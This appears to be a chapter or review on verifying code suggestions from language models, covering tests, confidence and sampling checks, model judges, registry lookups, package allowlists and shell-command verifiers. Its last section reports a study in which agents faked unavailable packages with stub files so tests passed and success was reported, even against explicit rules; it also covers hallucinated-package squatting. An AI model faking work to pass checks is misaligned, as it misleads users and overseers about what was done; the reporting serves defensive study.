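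Tests show how a program behaves on the inputs they cover. A test that calls `download` and then checks that the file is on disk would catch `retry_later`, but a test that only checks for errors would not. Code that calls a deprecated function usually passes its tests until an upgrade removes the function.

Tests written by a model can repeat its misunderstanding of the task. A valid test should fail on the faulty program and pass on the developers' fix, but in Cai and colleagues' study, only 30.5% to 48.4% of the models' tests did both. One bug appeared only when a program compared an object with itself, but Claude's test tried only comparisons involving empty values. Nine of the invalid tests that the researchers examined checked for the same wrong behavior that the model's own patch produced, so they passed on that patch and failed on the developers' fix.

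A stated requirement provides the standard that types and tests lack. "Extract tables from PDF files" rules out `tabula`, and "save the file before returning" rules out `retry_later`. Somebody still has to turn the requirement into a test or compare the code with it, and requirements are often incomplete. The request to try a download three times does not specify whether to retry when the server replies that the file does not exist, so two programs could handle that case differently and both satisfy the request.

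## Asking a model to check the suggestion

Tests and requirements miss some errors, so many systems also use a language model to check a suggestion. The check that needs the least compute uses the probabilities of the suggestion's tokens, on the assumption that they are lower when the model is wrong. A system can also run the model several times and compare the answers, on the assumption that wrong answers vary. Or it can have the same model or another one, known as a judge, evaluate the suggestion, which helps only if the judge does not make the same mistake.

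### How sure the model was

Jain and colleagues' selective search used the lowest token probability in a function's name, and worked well for cloud functions. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) takes a similar approach using each token's entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over the alternatives. It combines the average entropy over the answer with the highest value, because an average alone can hide one token the model was unsure about. If nine tokens of an install command have an entropy of 0.1 and a fragment of the package name has 2.0, the average is only 0.29. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, the combined score detected hallucinations better than any other tested method that needs only one run and no access to the model's internal activity.

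Models make some errors with high confidence, though. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model answered correctly every time, then asked them again after a harmless introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project. The model now got some of them wrong, and its certainty in 10% to 40% of those wrong answers was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

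Training a model to follow instructions made its wrong answers more confident. About a fifth of the wrong answers from the basic version of Mistral 7B had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of those from the instruction-following version had a probability of 0.9 or more. A threshold that suits one version of a model may therefore fail on another. The researchers chose the introductions to provoke errors, so these percentages don't show how often confident errors occur in normal use.

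### Ten answers to one question

To compare repeated answers, software groups those that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the groups:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the answers in group $i$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a system asks a model ten times for a package that retries failed downloads. If the model gives ten different names, each has a share of 0.1, and the entropy is $H = -10 \times 0.1 \times \ln 0.1 = 2.30$ nats. If it gives the invented name `easy_download_retry` all ten times, that name has a share of 1, and $H = -1 \times \ln 1 = 0$. Ten repetitions of a real name also give 0, so entropy can't distinguish these last two cases.

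*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) applied this method to language models, but only to detect arbitrary errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The paper excludes answers that are consistently wrong because the model learned a misconception.

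Errors caused by a strong association tend to repeat across samples. The association raises the probability of one wrong answer, and every sample is drawn from the same probabilities. If that answer has a probability of 0.95, all ten samples will give it about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). When the model has little information and nothing favors one answer, its guesses vary, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Both patterns occur with invented package names, many of which reappeared in all ten reruns and many in none.

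In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared how well several checks detect each kind of error. They counted an error as repeated if 15 further samples all agreed with the model's original answer. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions. Each score is the chance that the check rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

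| Check | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Entropy of repeated answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

A probe is a small classifier trained to recognize wrong answers from a model's internal activity. Entropy fails on repeated errors almost by definition, because answers that all agree have an entropy of about zero. Its score can fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary a little. More worryingly, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between samples but about as many repeated ones, so repeated sampling can catch a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

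Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, with 50 samples per question in each run. On the science questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong 52% of the time. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, it was still wrong 48% of the time, so selecting for agreement removed very few errors. Selecting for agreement worked better for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reasoning step by step, lowering the error rate from 42% to 28%.

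The science questions had only four options, so repeated samples could easily agree on a wrong one. On the mathematics questions, whose answers range from 0 to 999, agreement was a better guide to correctness for every model. Package names have even more possibilities, so sampling may work better for them than the science results suggest. These models are older, but Claude models up to Opus 4.7 showed similar overconfidence in a smaller check.

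### Surnames that predict a birthplace

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025; not the team that studied deprecated functions) planted associations of known strength in artificial training data. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer, and linked surnames to particular values of these attributes. With probability $\rho$, a person received the value linked to their surname, and otherwise a random one. If $\rho = 0.9$ and there were 100 cities, the surname would predict the city correctly $0.9 + 0.1/100 = 90.1\%$ of the time.

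The researchers trained small models on descriptions of 10,000 of these people. They then asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 of them, and of invented people whose names differed only in the middle name. The models could have learned the answers for the first group but had to make them up for the second. The checks included three measures based on token probabilities, a score based on the model's attention to earlier text, and probes of its internal activity.

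Some checks worked well at $\rho = 0$, but performance fell sharply as $\rho$ rose, and at 0.9 most no longer had reasonable precision. The same happened when the researchers added the invented people to an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. In another version, they linked the wording of a question to people's professions. Without the link, a check based on token probabilities separated learned answers from made-up ones almost perfectly, with a score of about 1.0, but the score collapsed as the link grew stronger.

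Wang and colleagues also trained models to answer "I don't know" when asked about unknown people. As $\rho$ rose, the models declined fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known people. Increasing the model size from 100 million to about 1 billion parameters did not help.

They explain the result with a simplified mathematical model in which every label is +1 or −1. If 99% of cases with a certain feature are labeled +1, their average label is $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1) = 0.98$. A learner that generalizes well predicts about 0.98 for every case with that feature, including new ones, so any fixed confidence threshold below 0.98 will accept its predictions for new cases too. The proof covers a simpler method called kernel regression, which approximates very wide neural networks under certain conditions, so it does not directly apply to commercial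 language models.

The experiment also defines error narrowly, counting any answer about an invented person as a hallucination. If that person were real, a guess from the surname would be right about 90% of the time at $\rho = 0.9$, and high confidence would be reasonable. The checks failed to distinguish memory from a good guess. That distinction still matters for an install command, because a name that follows the usual conventions may not exist.

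The evidence from larger models is correlational. The researchers asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 factual questions ten times each and measured how often the things named in the question and the answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The more they overlapped, the more consistent and confident the answers were. When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, a model named the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The wrong society's overlap with the phrase "computer scientist" was about eight times as high as the right one's. The controlled experiment did not test repeated sampling, so these correlations are the study's only evidence on that check.

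### When a second model agrees

A second model is useful to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about concepts that do not exist, such as which two particles are involved in the "Peterson interaction". The model that wrote a question also chose its "correct" answer. Each model then tried to answer the questions in a new session, with the four options shuffled.

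Random guessing would score 25%, but the models averaged 54% on the questions they answered. The average rose to 86% when the first model wrote a paragraph explaining its concept before writing the question, even though the answering models never received the paragraph. Memorized facts are unlikely to explain these scores, because web searches found nothing relevant for over 90% of the concepts.

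Some of the agreement came from clues in the options. Most of the models that wrote questions based on a paragraph made the "correct" option the longest more than half the time. The researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves and scored 35% on the first kind and 55% on the second, well below the models. They think overlapping training data is the main cause of the agreement. Models from before ChatGPT, which had less of that data, scored close to chance.

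A second model's approval of `easy_download_retry` may therefore reflect a shared expectation of what such a package would be called. But the test forced models to choose among four options, and its models date from 2024 or earlier. Churilov found 104 invented package names shared by five newer models, which is more direct evidence. The wording of the check also matters. Zhou and colleagues found that models recognized an invented concept more often when asked whether it was real than when "the concept does not exist" was one option in a quiz. A system should therefore ask a judge directly whether a package exists, rather than only whether the command looks right.

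Models also share errors on ordinary questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, versus 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. The vote did worse even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

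Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B had repeated it. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding, but the two can both be true because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. If the second model is wrong on 16% of the questions the first model got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the overlap is also 9.6%.

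Suppose 100 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong and a judge approves 855 (95%) of the right ones. If it also approves 20 of the wrong ones, 2.3% of the approved suggestions are wrong. If it shares errors with the model that made the suggestions and so approves 60 of the wrong ones, 6.6% are wrong, which is not much better than the original 10%.

Disagreement between models is more informative. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project that used models to translate code between programming languages. The project discovered its first silently wrong translation when a second model, brought in to save money, behaved differently on the same code. The paper treats disagreement as a reason to investigate, since two different translations can both be correct. A second model can also check an answer without writing its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures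 how low a probability the second model assigns to the text of the first model's answer, which can expose errors the first model made with confidence.

### A judge and a lookup compared

Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Inspector*, compared a judge with a program that looks up each name. They gave 51 pieces of Android code that called outdated functions to two open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Codestral 22B, and told the models which functions to use instead. The models still had to write the code around each new call, and they often invented parts of it.

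In one example, a model had to set the type of sound a media player would play. It used the constant `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which does not exist, and the method `setStreamType`, which exists in a different class. The lookup program catches both errors because it works out the type of each object in the code, then checks every name against the official Android specification for that type. A search for the name `setStreamType` alone would find it in the other class and miss the error.

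The judge, GPT-5 mini, received the old code, the new code and the signatures of the old and new functions. The researchers counted a detection only if the judge's explanation was also right.

| Measure | Qwen2.5 | Codestral |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty migrations, out of 51 | 32 | 36 |
| Migrations with an invented name | 26 | 21 |
| Lookup: recall | 73% | 90% |
| Lookup: share of flags that were right | 100% | 100% |
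| Judge: recall | 67% | 56% |
| Judge: share of flags that were right | 67% | 50% |

The judge's hits and misses add up to only 24 and 18 migrations with an invented name, instead of 26 and 21. Even if the judge had caught all five missing cases, its recall would have been 69% and 62%, still below the lookup's. A stronger objection is that only the lookup had the whole specification, so the comparison partly measures access to facts. The comparison also covers only one small judge and one set of libraries.

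Similarity to the correct code did not help identify migrations with invented names. On a standard similarity score from 0 to 1, Qwen2.5's migrations with invented names had a median of 0.84, and its other migrations had a median of 0.83. One migration with an invented name scored 0.96.

The lookup missed some wrong argument types and invented methods that shared a name with a real method but took different parameters. It also was not meant to catch the 6 Qwen2.5 and 15 Codestral migrations that were faulty but contained no invented names. The paper's own suggested correction has this kind of fault. It passes `setUsage` the constant `CONTENT_TYPE_MUSIC`, which Android defines for `setContentType`. The constant and both methods exist, and both methods accept an integer, so a check of names would not catch the mistake.

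### Judges with documents and tools

A judge is most useful for errors that a lookup misses, especially if it has the relevant facts. *Detecting and Fixing API Misuses of Data Science Libraries* (Galappaththi, Ribeiro and Nadi, 2025) gives the example of `SimpleImputer`, a tool that fills gaps in a data table. With the setting `strategy="mean"`, it replaces each gap with the column's average, but it drops any column that is completely empty. If the second column is empty, the tool removes it, and a program that later tries to read that column will crash. A lookup doesn't catch this error because every name and setting in the code is valid.

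The researchers tested models on 38 misuses and a corrected version of each, giving them the code, the rule from the documentation and a sample of the data. The best model scored 61% on F1, which combines the share of misuses caught with the share of flags that are right, and it repaired about half of the misuses. When the model had to find the rules and data itself, its F1 fell to 49%. These scores are too low to let the model decide alone, but many of the misuses depend on the data and are hard to find with static analysis.

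*LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports that model judges work particularly well on code translated from one programming language to another, because they can assess whether two differently written programs do the same thing.

OpenAI has used a model as a code reviewer on a much larger scale. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole project and run code than when it saw only the proposed change. OpenAI's programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is good evidence that many comments were useful, although a programmer can also act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one.

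The team designed the reviewer to raise few false alarms, even if it missed some bugs, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. Their formula works like the confidence threshold for showing a suggestion, but adds the cost of checking each comment. A comment with a probability $p$ of being right is worth making if

$$p\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{check}} - (1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}} > 0$$

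If a real bug would waste 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10, the reviewer should comment when the probability $p$ that the bug is real exceeds about 0.21.

The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so the reviewer could miss the same mistakes the writer does. When the researchers limited the reviewer's reasoning, its ability to find known bugs fell more for code written by the model than for code written by people. Access to the project partly compensates for this, because it gives the reviewer evidence from outside the model's training. For the download task, a reviewer with this access could open the definition of `retry_later`, find that it only adds the address to a queue, and run the code to confirm that no file appears.

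## Checking a suggestion before the system acts

Software that controls how the system draws tokens can intervene while the model is still writing a name, whereas a reviewer sees only the finished suggestion. This suits package names because a registry is a finite list, and a program can check each new character against it. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for Python packages.

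### Permitting only listed names

PackMonitor starts from a list of every package on PyPI, which had 706,618 names at the time. It converts the list into an automaton, a map of which characters can follow the ones already written. Every listed name has a path through the map, and no other name does. The system then works as follows:

1. A parser follows the model's output and does nothing while the model writes prose or ordinary code.
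2. When the model writes `pip install` in a code block, the parser turns the restriction on.
3. For each token in the vocabulary, the software checks whether adding its characters would still leave a path to at least one listed name.
4. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.
5. It permits a space or a line break, which would end the name, only if the characters so far form a complete listed name.
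6. The restriction ends with the command.

The permitted tokens then share all the probability. If $A$ is the set of permitted tokens, each token $i$ in it has the new probability

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in A} p_j}$$

Suppose the list contains only `requests`, `requests-cache` and `retrying`, and the model has written `pip install re`. For the next token, the model gives `load` a probability of 0.5, `quests` 0.3 and `trying` 0.2. No listed name begins with `reload`, so the software removes `load`, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

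This calculation doesn't depend on what the packages do, so a permitted name may still be the wrong one. In an example from the paper, a model asked to install Protocol Buffers, a data format, suggests `google-protobuf`, which is not on PyPI. The right package is `protobuf`. The software permits `google-` because many real names begin with it, and it never goes back to an earlier token. Once the model has written `google-`, it can only finish with the name of a package other than `protobuf`. `tabula` would also pass, since it is on the list.

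Liu, Liu and colleagues tested five open models from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on programming requests written by another model. They compared PackMonitor with two common remedies. One adds the names of real packages to the prompt, and the other asks the model to check its own answer. The table shows the share of suggested packages that did not exist.

| Model | No remedy | Real names in the prompt | Self-check | PackMonitor |
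|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.4% | 5.8% | 7.6% | 0% |
| CodeLlama | 6.3% | 5.9% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.7% | 5.2% | 4.2% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the models could not write an unlisted name. The tests are more informative about the method's drawbacks. Responses took 7% to 28% longer. The largest increase was 0.58 seconds, for CodeLlama, although the paper's text gives a worst case of about 0.2 seconds. Building the automaton takes over four seconds, so the system builds it once and loads it from storage for each request. Scores on a standard coding test did not change, but that test asks for short functions, which seldom involve install commands.

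The study did not measure whether the permitted packages suited the requests. It also covered only `pip install` commands in chat answers, so an invented name in an import statement or a requirements file would not be caught. The method needs direct control over the model's token scores, which most commercial services do not offer. The list of permitted packages must also be current, or the model cannot name newly published packages.

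### Editing the model instead

Developers can also change the model itself so that it is less likely to invent names. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called BOUND. The researchers took 50 prompts that often led a model to invent packages and measured which of its weight matrices (large tables of parameters) most affected how likely it was to produce invented names rather than real ones. They then added a small trainable correction to the five matrices with the largest effect. Training made the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, with a penalty for changing the model's other output. This took under two minutes on average.

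The table shows the share of packages that did not exist, averaged over three open models, on prompts that the training had not used.

| Task | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending packages | 44.2% | 15.3% |
| Writing install commands | 33.4% | 22.0% |
| Writing code | 26.2% | 22.8% |

The starting rates are high because the researchers chose prompts that caused problems. The training used package recommendations, and it helped less on tasks that were less similar to them. For install commands, where an error does the most direct harm, the rate fell by only a third.

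A low rate of invented packages can also be misleading. On Llama 3.1, two of the methods compared with BOUND eliminated invented packages from install commands, but the model then named no real packages either. Tests of such methods should therefore also count how many answers contain a real package.

In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) report a larger reduction, 88%. Their software keeps varying its prompts to find those that make the model invent package names, then trains the model to avoid those names. It relies on the registry to label each name as real or invented, so if an attacker has already registered an invented name, the training will reinforce it. BOUND reduces this risk by accepting only packages with a release from before the model's training data ended. Neither method brings the rate to zero, so an edited model still needs its output checked.

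### What "found" and "not found" prove

A registry lookup works with any model. Before installing a package, a program queries the registry for the exact name to check whether it exists, but the query may fail. Churilov checked thousands of names and counted any timeout or server error as "unknown". An agent should likewise separate "found", "not found" and "unknown", because treating a timeout as "not found" discards valid suggestions, and treating it as "found" lets invented ones through.

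"Not found" means only that this registry currently has no package with that exact name. The name might be a correct import name, like `yaml`, or belong to a package on a company's private server. As Churilov recounts, a researcher named Birsan showed in 2021 that a package manager can silently install a public package in place of a private one with the same name. The lookup should therefore query the same registry the installer will use.

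A "found" result proves only that somebody has published something under the name. Anyone with an email address can do so, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews a first upload. The security company Aikido describes how a researcher, Bar Lanyado, tested the danger by publishing a harmless package under an invented name, `huggingface-cli`. The package got more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months, and Alibaba copied the install command into the instructions for one of its public projects. A lookup would have returned the same result for a harmful package.

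Sometimes a lookup finds only a placeholder. Thirteen of the npm names in Churilov's data belonged to placeholders that npm had put in place of malware. A program can detect many such cases by also querying OSV, a public database that includes records of malicious packages. A package with no record there may still be malicious, since somebody has to discover and report the malware first.

The lookup should happen just before the action, because a name can get a new owner after the model suggests it. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) use a hook, a program that the agent's software runs before carrying out a request from the model. When the agent tries to save a file that lists the project's packages, the hook looks up each one. If a package does not exist or its listed version is out of date, the hook blocks the change and tells the model why. The model cannot skip this check, although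 it could skip an instruction in its prompt.

### Age, ownership and approved lists

A suggested package may exist and still be malicious, so many systems now also require a release to be a minimum age before they install it. Brockmeier (2026), in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, reports that William Woodruff reviewed ten prominent attacks on open-source packages from 2024 and 2025. Most were detected less than a week after they began. Woodruff recommends waiting seven days before installing any new release and expects this to cut exposure by 80% to 90%.

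The wait also protects against malicious new versions of a trusted package. According to Datadog Security Labs, a delay of even one day would have blocked the malicious versions of Axios, a popular JavaScript library for web requests. In npm, the setting is one line, `min-release-age=7`. Five package managers added such a setting within six months, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). Renovate, an older tool, has had one since 2019, but *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) explains that its purpose was stability, because authors could withdraw an npm package within 72 hours of release.

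Brockmeier also reports Cal Paterson's objection that people who wait are relying on others to get hacked first. Paterson would prefer registries to hold every release for a few days before distributing it. Woodruff replied that security companies detect the malware, and that they have a financial incentive to find it quickly. If so, the delay still works even if most people adopt it. The delay also holds back security fixes, so the rule needs exceptions.

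The waiting period conflicts with a rule like YUL's, which blocks every version except the latest. A system that enforced both would accept no version for a week after each release. It could instead require the newest release that is at least a week old, with an exception for urgent fixes. Sharma and colleagues also found that agents sometimes deliberately chose an older version for compatibility, so whether a version is acceptable, unlike whether a package exists, depends on the project.

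A package's age doesn't show whether it suits the task. `tabula`, last released in 2012, would pass any waiting period. A hostile package that nobody has reported for a month would also pass a seven-day rule.

Ownership is weaker evidence of a package's safety than it seems. The detector in *Names Can Hurt*, which bases about 82% of its decisions on listed maintainers and a GitHub link, tends to flag legitimate new packages. PyPI's public interface generally hides the maintainers, and a new package may lack both listed maintainers and a GitHub link for months. An attacker can also add a link to a real project, which the paper does not test. Even a release from the right owner's account may be unsafe, since in many of the attacks Brockmeier describes, attackers used stolen credentials to publish under the owner's name.

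Instead of relying on these signs, an organization can list the packages its staff have reviewed and have the system refuse the rest. PackMonitor can use such a list in place of the PyPI index. The list excludes invented names even after somebody registers them, and it excludes `tabula` unless someone approved it. It should also specify versions, because an update to an approved package can be malicious. However, the system will refuse many good packages, so the agent needs a way to request additions, and someone has to answer those requests. The model can still choose the wrong package from the list.

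### Shell commands

A shell command is a line that tells the computer to run a program, usually with options that begin with one or two dashes. Besides the file edits described earlier, Althoubi tested checks on 9,930 shell commands for 482 programs. One-fifth were valid commands from a collection of human-written examples. Althoubi made the rest by introducing one of four faults, in equal numbers: a program that does not exist, broken syntax, an invalid long option such as `--colr`, or an invalid short option.

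The verifier makes three checks. It runs `bash -n`, which parses a command without executing it. It uses `which` to find out whether the program is installed. Then it compares each option with a list extracted from the program's help text and manual. If it cannot extract any options, as happened for 9% of the programs, it lets the command through.

| Checks | Faulty commands caught | Valid commands wrongly flagged |
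|---|---|---|
| Program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Syntax, program exists | 50.0% | 0% |
| The same, plus long options | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| The same, plus all options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, but abstaining on ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

All 198 false alarms in the fourth row came from real options missing from the extracted lists. Many of these options were ambiguous because letters after a single dash can be separate options, as in `grep -rn`, or spell one option, as in `find -name`. In the last row, the verifier abstains whenever several letters follow a single dash, which removes about 30% of the false alarms.

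Abstaining did not reduce the share of faults caught, but only because none of the faults in the test had this form. In real use, the verifier would miss some faults. For example, the download program `curl` has an option called `--retry`, but the verifier would let through `-retry`, with one dash.

The 95.8% detection rate is weaker evidence than it appears. Althoubi used `which` and `bash -n` to confirm that commands were faulty, and the verifier uses the same two tools, so it was very likely to catch them. The invalid options were absent from the programs' help text and manuals, which the verifier also checks. The false-alarm rate is more informative because people wrote the valid commands independently. Only 42 commands came from a real model, a version of Claude, and all were valid, so the study cannot show what share of a model's actual mistakes the verifier would catch.

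The zeros in the last column also have exceptions in practice. `bash -n` rejects an incomplete fragment that the agent means to finish later, and `which` does not recognize shortcuts defined by the user. Althoubi recommends abstaining in these cases. When the lists of options are already stored, the whole check takes about 2.5 milliseconds per command, which is fast enough to run every time.

### Why exact checks should block and uncertain ones warn

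Four-fifths of Althoubi's commands were faulty, and 98% of the verifier's flags were right. An agent that mostly writes valid commands would get a very different result. If $b$ is the share of commands that are faulty, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 commands are faulty and the verifier's error rates stay the same. The verifier catches 0.958 × 20, or about 19, of the faulty commands and wrongly flags 0.07 × 980, or about 69, of the valid ones. Only 19 of the 88 flags, roughly 22%, are correct.

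A flag's reliability depends on which check raised it. If the 20 faulty commands contain the same mix of faults as the benchmark, the syntax and program checks catch 10 of them with no false alarms, so the system can safely block the commands they flag. The option check catches 9 more but raises all 69 false alarms, so only about 12% of its flags are right. Blocking every command it flags would stop more than seven valid commands for each faulty one, which is worthwhile only if running a faulty command does more than about seven times as much harm as stopping a valid one.

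Running a command with an invented option usually does little harm, because most programs reject an unknown option with an error message. Althoubi therefore recommends that the option check issue a warning and let the command run. The warning should name the suspicious option so that the model can look it up in the program's help text. For a command that deletes files or publishes something, a system could reasonably require the model to look up the option first. None of these checks detects a valid command that does the wrong thing, such as deleting the wrong folder.

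### An order for the checks

The system should start with the checks that take the least compute and give the most certain results. This order is also safer, because a type checker often needs the library installed, and installing a package can run its code. The system therefore has to decide whether to trust the package before it checks types or runs tests.

1. Parse the suggestion. A parser rejects a missing colon or an unclosed quotation mark. Invented names and parameters get through.
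2. Check existence. The system looks up each program, package, function and parameter, and applies the waiting period and any approved list to packages. An agent should also search for a repository's owner before cloning. `retry_later` passes, as does a hostile package that is old enough and that nobody has reported.
3. Check the location. The file must be unchanged since the model read it, and the quoted text must have one clear match, as Robust-Apply requires. The right place can still receive the wrong change.
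4. Check types. With annotations, this catches the `retries` parameter, but it misses two text arguments in the wrong order.
5. Run the tests on an isolated copy of the project. This can catch `retry_later`, but tests miss any behavior they do not cover.
6. Review the result against the request. A person or a model judge can notice that the change does not do what the programmer wanted, unless the judge shares the model's mistake or the request is unclear.

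A system has good reason to block a suggestion if it fails to parse, if a lookup returns a definite "not found", or if its quoted text matches nowhere. A type checker raises too many false alarms to justify blocking, so its report should prompt the model to look again. A failed test should stop the change until someone determines whether the code or the test is wrong.

An agent that works overnight needs all six steps. For ghost text in an editor, parsing and a quick search of a stored index may be enough, because the text has to appear almost instantly and the programmer will read it.

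### After a refusal

A refusal helps most when it includes the correction. In tests of YUL, the hook's message named the latest version. Among runs that had started with an outdated version, the agent switched to the latest one in 39 of 42 with Claude Opus 5.5 and 52 of 54 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. More than half of these cases involved GitHub Actions, a service for automating work on a repository, and needed only a newer version number.

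An invented package is harder to correct because the hook has no correct name to offer. The model could satisfy the request for a real package with another package like `tabula`. Retrying is also unreliable. In *Names Can Hurt*, a second attempt at a higher temperature fixed only 28 of 114 failures. The message should include the failed name, the registry searched, and descriptions of any likely alternatives. The new suggestion then has to go through all the checks again.

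When no correct suggestion is possible, an agent may fake one. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) asked agents to make projects ready to run when the projects needed a package the agents had no legitimate way to obtain, for example because it was on a private server. When the installation failed, the agents usually wrote a stub, a file with the missing package's name but none of its function, so that the tests would pass. The surrounding software then mostly reported success, which hid the installer's error.

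In one set of runs with Qwen3.5 Plus, the agent faked the package in all 16 attempts. Matter then added a rule to the prompt that prohibited replacements and told the agent to report the problem, but it still faked the package in 15 of 24 runs. With the same rule in the project's documentation, the agent faked the package in 21 of 24 runs, partly because in many runs it never opened the file.

Matter built a simpler agent with a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. It did better, faking nothing in 16 runs with Qwen3.5 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna. For this to work in the two existing agents, Matter had to add a dedicated tool for reporting that the task was impossible. One of those agents also needed a new prompt that put less emphasis on passing tests.

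The true rate of fakes could still be as high as 17% after sixteen runs without one. A system should therefore also look for stubs by checking whether the agent created a file or folder named after the package it could not install.
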